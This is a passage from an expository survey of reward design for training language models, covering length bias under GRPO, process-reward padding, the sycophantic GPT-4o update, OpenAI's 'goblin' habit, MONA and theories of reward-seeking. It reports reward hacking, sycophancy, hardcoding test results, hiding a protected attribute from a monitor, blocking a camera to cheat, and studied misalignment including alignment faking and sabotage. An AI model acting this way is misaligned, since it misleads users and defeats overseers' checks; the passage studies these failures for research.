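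Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, as in DIVER's training. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of four answers are right, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO then divides this number by the length of the answer and applies the result to every token.

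If a penalty of −1 is divided evenly among the tokens of a wrong answer, a 100-token answer gets −0.01 per token and a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. Training discourages the long answer less, so the model's wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, training favours short ones because they get a larger reward per token. A designer would not find this problem by inspecting the reward, because padding a wrong answer never increases its reward.

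Liu and colleagues checked five open-source programs for PPO, an older method, and found the same division by length in all of them, although its published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

Their repair, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the spread. In a test on a small model, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly, but after the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under the original method. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the diagnosis, since models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained on right ones alone. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr.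 GRPO when a model's answers get longer but no more accurate.

### Penalties for length

The obvious way to get shorter answers is to charge for each token, and it can go badly wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes a test on a model with a billion parameters, with this reward:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

After 50 training steps, the model's average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward, calculated as accuracy minus the length penalty, rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because under the penalty a quick guess earned more reward than a worked solution.

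A common alternative penalizes only right answers for their length, so a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is. As with DIVER's bonus, a model can still increase its reward by giving up some accuracy. Suppose careful answers are right 90% of the time and lose 0.3 for length, while quick ones are right 80% of the time and lose 0.1. The careful answers average 0.63 and the quick ones 0.72. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simple mixtures of this kind often lower performance, and gives a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question as one reason.

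A method called ALP is meant to correct that mismatch by multiplying the penalty by the share of attempts at the question that the model gets right. With a base penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token answer loses 0.09 on a question the model solves nine times in ten and 0.01 on one it solves once in ten. The penalty therefore puts little pressure on the model to shorten its answers to hard questions.

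Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several such methods at different strengths. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Without a penalty, one model wrote over 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and got 19.5% right, while its best version trained with ALP wrote about 6,600 and got 24.7%. Another model did as well without a penalty as with any of them. A moderate penalty can therefore improve accuracy as well as shorten the output, but no single strength suits every model.

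Nohara and colleagues also found out why very long answers did worse. They asked each model the same question many times and noted its most frequent answer. As the reasoning grew longer, that answer was right more often, but individual attempts strayed from it more, which made any one attempt less reliable.

Setting a target length is no safer. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that produces search queries, points out that a model can fill a prescribed number of tokens with repetition. It also explains that length is a poor reward in either direction, because a short answer may be concise or may be a popular guess made without using the input, while a long one may contain padding or a necessary inference.

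### Format and language in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, received two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for format, which required it to put its reasoning between a pair of markers. If each reward is worth 1, a wrong answer with the markers in place earns as much as a correct answer without them.

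The format reward did little harm, partly because a model can earn it only once per answer and can easily earn it every time. GRPO compares answers within a group, so when all of them have the right format, the extra 1 raises each score and the group average equally and cancels out. The reward then has no effect on training until an answer leaves out the format markers.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the second model, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so reasoning that is 90% in that language earns 0.9. Unlike the per-word bonus, this reward cannot exceed 1, however long the answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one therefore cannot outscore it through language alone.

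When DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a model with seven billion parameters, mathematics results were comparable with and without it, but coding results were slightly worse with it. The developers kept the reward despite this small loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. Unlike a typical shaping reward, this one served a second goal, readability, rather than leading the model to correct answers.

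*Think Natively* (2025) shows the same trade-off in a small multilingual model. When its developers left out the reward for staying in the user's language, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. The other rewards evidently favoured English.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

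OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

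Adding a reward signal can lead a model to flatter users even if the existing signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the two signals share the total weight, the honest answer gets the higher combined score as long as the primary signal has more than about 45% of the weight. Below that, the flattering answer scores higher, and further training makes the model more flattering.

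OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the model did well on the general tests. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had started to reward, so flattery could improve both the reward and the trial results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them, a decision it now calls wrong.

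OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

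OpenAI published no weights or measurements and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the thumbs signal's exact contribution is unknown. Experiments by other researchers make the general explanation plausible. Beigi and colleagues tested whether models would stand by a correct answer when a user disagreed. Ordinary training with a reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%.

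### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

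The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The developers wanted playful language but did not intend to favour this kind of it.

The model received this reward only when its instructions told it to be nerdy. But as mentions of goblins rose in that setting during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. They then spread to a further model. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for the next round of imitation training, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. (OpenAI also found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres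 and pigeons. Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

### Habit or aim

A trained style can thus persist after the conditions that rewarded it are gone. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) tested whether it also persists when a model is told to avoid it. Twelve models wrote essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid headings, bullet points, bold text and lists. With the instruction, that formatting disappeared almost entirely from all twelve models' essays. Some models still used em dashes, which the instruction did not mention.

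In a second test, four of the models were also explicitly told not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 8.46 per thousand words without instructions to none, and GPT-5.4 also dropped to none. The other two models used far fewer but did not stop completely. GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 to 3.86 per thousand words, and DeepSeek V3 from 8.66 to 1.57.

Freeburg attributes the differences between models mainly to training on human preferences. The evidence for that is thin, because the companies have not published the rewards they used. In the only comparison of a model before and after such training, a small Llama model went from four em dashes in about 8,000 words to none. The experiment does show that some habits of style persist despite instructions and others do not, whatever caused them.

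A style that persists could be either a habit or something the model aims at. Blocking the usual way of producing the style could help distinguish the two, just as Knox and Stone learned more about their robots by blocking the usual path to the water. If developers stop a model from repeating itself, a model that aims at length should find other padding, such as extra examples or caveats, while one with a habit of repetition should write less. A model that aims to mention goblins should steer the conversation towards them, while one with a habit should mention them only where a playful metaphor would fit anyway. OpenAI reports no such steering, so the goblins look like a habit.

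The long wrong answers under GRPO are an even clearer case. They earned no extra reward, so reward-seeking doesn't explain their length. They grew long because the update rule discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones.

Sycophancy is harder to classify than repeated use of the word "goblin" because it takes a different form with each user. The model has to praise one user's poem and share another's anger, which requires some grasp of what each wants to hear. It might be aiming at the user's approval, or it might have a broad habit of agreeing. If a user says convincingly that they value contradiction, a model that seeks approval should start to disagree, while one with a habit of agreeing should continue to agree.

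Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results directly into its code. Its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. A habit of style cannot easily explain this transfer, because rigged tests and flattery share no vocabulary. The model may have learned something more general, such as pleasing whatever scores it, but the training could also have weakened its tendency to give correct answers without teaching it a new goal.

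### What the remedies change

Some remedies remove the incentive. OpenAI stopped training with the reward that favoured goblins. DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs comparable in length, so that its reward model had less opportunity to learn that longer is better. Dr. GRPO keeps the same reward but changes the update rule so that it no longer pushes the model towards long wrong answers.

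Removing a reward model's preference for length can show that it learned little else. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the link between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Balancing the conversation pairs barely weakened the link. Adding a length penalty to the reward did not work reliably either, and in two of the three settings the reward then did not rise during training.

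Beigi and colleagues adjust the reward for each answer. They train a detector on the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is good rather than exploiting a flaw, and they cut the reward when that probability is low. In the simplest version, an estimate of 10% would reduce a reward of 2 to 0.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4% with almost no loss of helpfulness, and shortened the average summary from 341 tokens to 157. The method depends on the detector recognising the exploit.

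Keeping the model close to its starting point is a cruder method. A stronger penalty for drifting discourages every change, good or bad, but the reward model still scores flattery as highly as before. In the same experiments, the stronger penalty reduced sycophancy only to 53.8%, and helpfulness fell by 9.1 points.

Other measures affect only the score. Rescaling all rewards by the same mean and standard deviation doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the long wrong answer still scores higher than the short right one. Rescaling can shorten answers in practice, probably because it changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Comparing models only on answers of similar length makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't change the models' behavior.

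Correcting a reward does not remove a habit that a model has already learned from it. OpenAI was able to replace the flattering GPT-4o with an earlier version. But it found the source of the references to goblins only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, that suppressed them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references.

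## Rewarding each reasoning step or only the answer

A language model may write dozens of lines before it answers a math problem. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so a model that makes one slip in line 30 gets the same 0 as a model that writes nonsense throughout. A process reward gives each step a score, which shows where the reasoning went wrong. Step scores work well for choosing the best of many finished solutions, but models trained to maximize them have often stopped solving the problems.

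### How a step gets its score

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people read solutions written by a language model and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They used 800,000 of these labels to train a process reward model, a network that estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities.

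They compared this network with an outcome reward model, which learns to predict only whether the final answer is right. For each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams, each model picked the solution it rated best out of 100. The process model's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

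Padding a solution with empty steps doesn't raise its score if the score is the product of each step's probability of being correct. Five steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.77 and a sum of 4.75. Adding ten empty steps, also at 0.95, lowers the product to 0.46 but raises the sum to 14.25. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so if these probabilities are used as rewards, every extra step increases the total.

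Human labels for each reasoning step are expensive. Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, produces labels automatically by having a language model continue the solution from each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a version with eight continuations, which counts a step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. A step that adds nothing passes this test easily because it doesn't reduce the model's chance of solving the problem. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will reach the right answer about 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues cite research that found such automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

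### Needless steps

Gao and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics problems, with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus the process score of every step. Its solutions grew longer and were divided into more and more steps. One solution, which earned 146.42 in total, began with lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were little more than single words or emoji, but the ones shown still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and even at 0.12 each, 42 such steps earn more than a right answer.

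Training with step scores lowered the model's accuracy on competition problems from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The step scores rewarded the model for continuing to write, as a bonus for length would. Rewarding only correct answers instead raised accuracy to 30.6%.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.3 become 0, 0 and −0.6. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total reward, and steps that score below the threshold lower it. As a side effect, a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward.

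The other repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, since the reward for the answer covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. In a five-step solution whose first four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards add up like this:

(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel and the sum equals the first score. Adding a hundred steps in the middle would leave the total at 0.9.

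Potential-based shaping cancels intermediate scores in the same way, but it subtracts the old score from the new one. Without discounting, its total is the final potential minus the potential of the question, which the model cannot change. Delta subtracts the new score from the old one, which leaves the score of the first step, and the model writes that step. The model can therefore gain up to 1 by opening with a line that scores well, compared with 5 for a right answer.

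The order of subtraction also changes what each step gets credit for. Training credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that point onwards. Under Delta, the scores of later steps cancel out, so the sum is the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The model therefore learns from process scores much as the short-sighted agents learned from people's praise.

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little accuracy. On the same problems, accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone.

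### Paying for progress

A step score can measure how good the current position is or how much the last step improved it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for rewarding the improvement. Before and after each step, they estimate the probability that another policy, the "prover", would reach the correct answer from that point, and they use the change in that probability as the reward.

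Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, stays there after an empty remark, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.8, and reaches 1 with the right answer. The step rewards are 0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, the final chance minus the first. This has the form of potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. The final potential is not zero, but that does no harm here because it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the total ranks solutions exactly as the answer reward does.

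However, a total that only repeats the answer reward would add little to it. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step with its own progress, but not that of later steps, and add this credit to the step's effect on the final answer. A useful step then earns credit even if the solution ends badly. This method loses the theorem's guarantee, because the prover might do well from a position that the model being trained cannot use.

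The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step doubles a model's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover is the same model with four attempts, the step raises its chance from 34% to 59% and earns a reward of 0.25. With 32 attempts, the step raises its chance from 97% to almost 100% and earns 0.03.

When the researchers instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from that point, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can usually solve the problem from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing earned a high score. A reward for progress would have given each rephrasing about 0.

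Setlur and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma model with two and nine billion parameters. Training with progress rewards made the models over 7% more accurate than training with an outcome reward model alone, and about six times as efficient with training samples. Earlier automatic step rewards had gained only 1–2%. The two-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a prover does not have to be stronger than the model being trained.

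### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as credit, and later steps get none. The table compares the two rules for an invented solution in which good steps have positive scores and bad steps have negative ones.

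| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Make a plan | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Draw a wrong conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, training encourages the restatement and the plan and discourages the calculation. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them. When the minimum step reward is used instead, training discourages everything up to the mistake, much as an outcome reward would.

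They tested both rules on a Qwen model that averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average had dropped to around 30%. With the minimum, step scores alone brought the model to the accuracy of answer-based training in about 30% of the updates. At their best, the two were about equal. (The paper gives averages of 49.3% for step scores and 48.3% for answers, but the five results it lists for step scores also average 48.3%.)

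Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average gain was less than one point. The checked answers also made training more stable.

Using the minimum still gives the model an incentive to stop early. In the table, a solution that ended after the plan would score 0.8. In every run without checked answers, the model eventually found such a shortcut. It replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. The reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so a harmless remark gets the same score even when it is the whole reply.

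*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar result. One model learned to write a single sensible step and then stop. With a differently trained reward model, it wrote the full solution as one long step. The main reason for having a process reward is to show where a mistake occurred, and the feedback no longer did this.

### DeepSeek's choice, and steps for agents

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers also worried about hacking of learned outcome rewards, so they used fixed rules and program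 tests for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition without any reward for the content of its reasoning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Process models are often better than outcome models at choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

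Judging steps is harder still for agents that browse the web or operate software, because a single search or click is rarely right or wrong on its own. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising during training while its task completion rate peaked and then fell.

Work from 2026 tries to base step rewards on something more reliable than a learned score. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process scores as the main reward and makes step-level feedback depend on a verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with automatic checks on each step of a program. A check could confirm, for example, that a step meant to produce a date has produced one. But a useless step can also pass such a check, so rewarding every passed check could bring the padding back.

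### What an outcome reward pays for

An outcome reward gives no credit for extra steps, but it rewards any route to a passing result. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained this way regularly reach right answers through wrong reasoning. The checker can also fail. In one run that combined step and outcome rewards, Cheng and colleagues found that the model had begun to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

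A model can pass programming tasks by gaming the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how learning to do this affects a model's wider behaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also began to pretend to be aligned with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage.

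When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to act against them, while permitted cheating does not. Both training setups rewarded cheating, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

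Rewarding each reasoning step is meant to prevent shortcuts by favoring reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues add that it shows exactly where errors occur and is easier for people to interpret. DeepSeek's developers, however, worried that human ideas of good reasoning might keep a model from finding better methods.

Step rewards also don't remove the incentive to game the outcome. If the model is still trained on the final reward, it does best by writing steps that look good and lead to a high final score.

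### Approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this objection in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its immediate reward plus the later rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

reward now + approval

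The agent can still follow a long plan, but it learns to do so only where the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. The overseer's approval must not depend on what happened after the step. If that approval always equalled the best return available from the next state, the agent would act optimally, just as an agent with a perfect potential function needs to look only one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step. The proof covers the incentives that training creates and does not guarantee good behaviour. A model could still set up a later cheat by accident or because of a tendency it already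 had.

Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a programming task, a model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The MONA model was trained with the same reward rules, but the reward for its code did not affect how it learned to write tests. It earned less reward than the ordinary model but did better on the thorough tests.

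In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its summaries passed the monitor, but in one example it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

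The third setting was a small grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. The agent could block the camera with one box, then get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirms from the published data that ordinary training ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%. With MONA the rate was zero, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

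### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to find it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

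MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write the expected results of the tests directly into its code. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge and get approval from a source that does not reward the cheat. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries.

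Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer of the grid task with a learned one, which estimated the chances that an action would lead to intended behaviour and to cheating. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have needed more training. Because they could hardly do the task, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that they were safe.

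### Many near ends or one distant end?

Dense rewards might give an agent many near-term ends, one for each kind of rewarded step, while a sparse reward might give it one distant end. Most of these experiments cannot test this because they record only what models did while the reward was in place. The empty steps, rephrased questions and "Thank you" replies all earned reward, so a model might produce them because it values such steps for their own sake, because it wants the score, or out of habit.

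The hypothesis also does not distinguish how often rewards arrive from how far back training credits earlier steps for later rewards. Delta uses the same step scores as the reward that led to padding, and MONA rewards every step without giving the agent a reason to set up later rewards. So frequent rewards alone do not lead to padding. In Gao's experiment, padding increased the total reward because training added up the step scores over the whole solution.

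In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through their tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So rewarding a step does not always make a model take it, let alone pursue it as an end in itself.

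Rewarding only the answer can still produce many intermediate behaviours, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis. R1-Zero received no reward for checking its work or trying another approach, yet it learned to do both, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. These behaviours could all be means to a right answer, which would fit a more careful version of the hypothesis, or some could have become habits.

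MacDiarmid and colleagues provide the best evidence about what a model carries over from training to other tasks, because they tested their model on tasks that had no coding test to pass. The model still misbehaved, although a model whose only goal was a passing score would have had no reason to. But the misbehaviour could come from a general disposition rather than a new goal, and the experiment did not compare sparse rewards with dense ones.

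A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a score for each step and the other with a score only for the answer, until they were equally accurate. Both would then train on problems that have a reliable one-line solution, with a reward only for the answer and a length limit that made long solutions likely to fail. If the copy trained on step scores kept breaking its work into steps after the other had stopped, the steps would be either a goal in themselves or a persistent habit. Forbidding the usual layout could help distinguish the two, as it could for habits of style.

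## Reward signal, rewarded feature or habit: comparing the cases

Researchers disagree about what training with rewards normally produces. Some expect a capable agent to pursue the reward signal itself. Others expect a collection of strengthened habits, or an agent that wants whatever earned the reward. The bicycle, boat and goblin cases each fit more than one of these descriptions, and only a few experiments can distinguish between those descriptions.

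### The argument for habit

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led up to it, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and picking it up. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, and even has a reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and so collect less rubbish.

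The mathematics of training fits this picture. In REINFORCE, one of the methods that Turner's argument covers, each action changes the network's weights like this:

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed, and α is the learning rate. A return of 10 moves the weights ten times as far as a return of 1, but the network need not represent the return.

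Turner argues that training can select for agents that collect a lot of reward without producing agents that mainly want reward, just as evolution selected for descendants without producing animals that mainly want descendants. Also, suppose that reaching a goal always brings the reward and that the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and collecting reward, so an agent that wanted the reward itself would have no advantage.

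Certain algorithms also provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. A person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it, however rewarding it would have been. This answer is less convincing for agents in simulations, which can try almost anything without lasting damage, just as the boat could crash repeatedly in the lagoon.

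Turner later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, that do not use a model of the environment. In the essay, Turner also allows that reward can become a secondary motive. He suspects, for instance, that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

### The argument for the reward signal

The bicycle agent never received its reward as an input, but a learner that does receive it can come to rely on it. Suppose one lever gives a reward on 80% of pulls and another on 20%, and these rates occasionally swap. A network without memory, trained while the left lever is better, learns to pull left. If the rates swap after training stops, it keeps pulling left forever.

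A network with a memory of its pulls and rewards can learn to detect swaps if it has trained through many of them. Suppose that, given the pulls so far, the left lever has a 99% chance of still being the better one. An unrewarded pull is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99. The network does best to change levers after the fourth unrewarded pull in a row, when a swap becomes more likely than not, and it can do so even though its weights no longer change.

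The same training method can produce both networks, so we can't tell from the update formula whether a trained network will respond to information about its reward. A network can also have access to that information and not respond to it. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit coloured spheres could observe its penalties, but it kept following a bot that led it to the wrong spheres. Following the bot had always worked during training, so the agent had probably never needed to change course after a penalty.

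Other agents compare expected rewards explicitly. Knox and Stone's robot frog predicted how its trainer would reward each move and planned the route with the highest total predicted reward. It pursued praise in a fairly literal sense, though strictly it maximised its own prediction of that praise.

The best argument that language models might pursue the reward signal is that they are trained on many different tasks. A goal specific to mazes or to sonnets helps only with that task, while working out what the grader will reward helps with both, so training might strengthen that more than any single task-specific goal. Turner acknowledges this possibility but adds that the same training also strengthens doing the tasks themselves.

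A model that understands its training but has some other goal might also seek reward instrumentally, to keep training from changing that goal. It would then have no reason to pursue reward once training was over. High scores during training are therefore consistent with a model that wants reward, one that wants to do the task, or one that is protecting some other goal.

### What the bicycle wants, according to five theories

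The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire best supports the view that an agent wants the rewarded feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In the version he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, to want something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward.

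Suppose the taste of coffee sets off a learning signal in someone's brain that strengthens whatever led to the coffee. On this theory, the person wants the taste of coffee because a representation of that taste drives the learning. The learning signal is part of how wanting works, and the person need not want it or even know that it exists.

According to the theory, what the agent riding the bicycle wanted depends on whether the program that calculated its reward counts as part of the agent. The program checked whether the bicycle had moved towards the goal and whether it had fallen. If the program is part of the agent, the agent wanted to get closer to the goal and stay upright, and had no desire to ride in circles. If the program is part of the environment, as in the usual formal model, the agent had no desires at all. Any desires the agent had end when the learning stops, even though it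 keeps riding exactly as before.

Other theories of desire lead to different conclusions. The most widely held kind ties desire to action. In the simplest version, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that bring it about, which would mean that the bicycle wanted to circle. But this version also implies that a person who stutters wants to stutter. A more careful version requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about. The bicycle had no beliefs about other ways to circle or to reach the goal, so on this version it wanted neither.

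Pleasure-based theories hold that wanting something requires a disposition to enjoy it, and nothing suggests that the bicycle enjoyed anything. On another group of theories, wanting something means believing that it is good or having it appear good to you. These theories already have trouble with rats, which seem to want to escape from cats without having any idea of the good. The high numbers in the bicycle's table could count as a primitive appearance of goodness, but they belong to single movements of the handlebars and the rider's weight, not to circles or destinations. On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based theory, a person who wants something keeps noticing apparent reasons for it, and the bicycle had no such thoughts.

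Depending on the theory, the bicycle-riding agent wanted to circle, wanted to get closer to the goal, or wanted nothing. No experiment can decide which of these answers uses the word "desire" correctly, but researchers can check many of the facts the theories rely on, such as what drives the learning or whether the agent would find another route.

### Rewards as evidence

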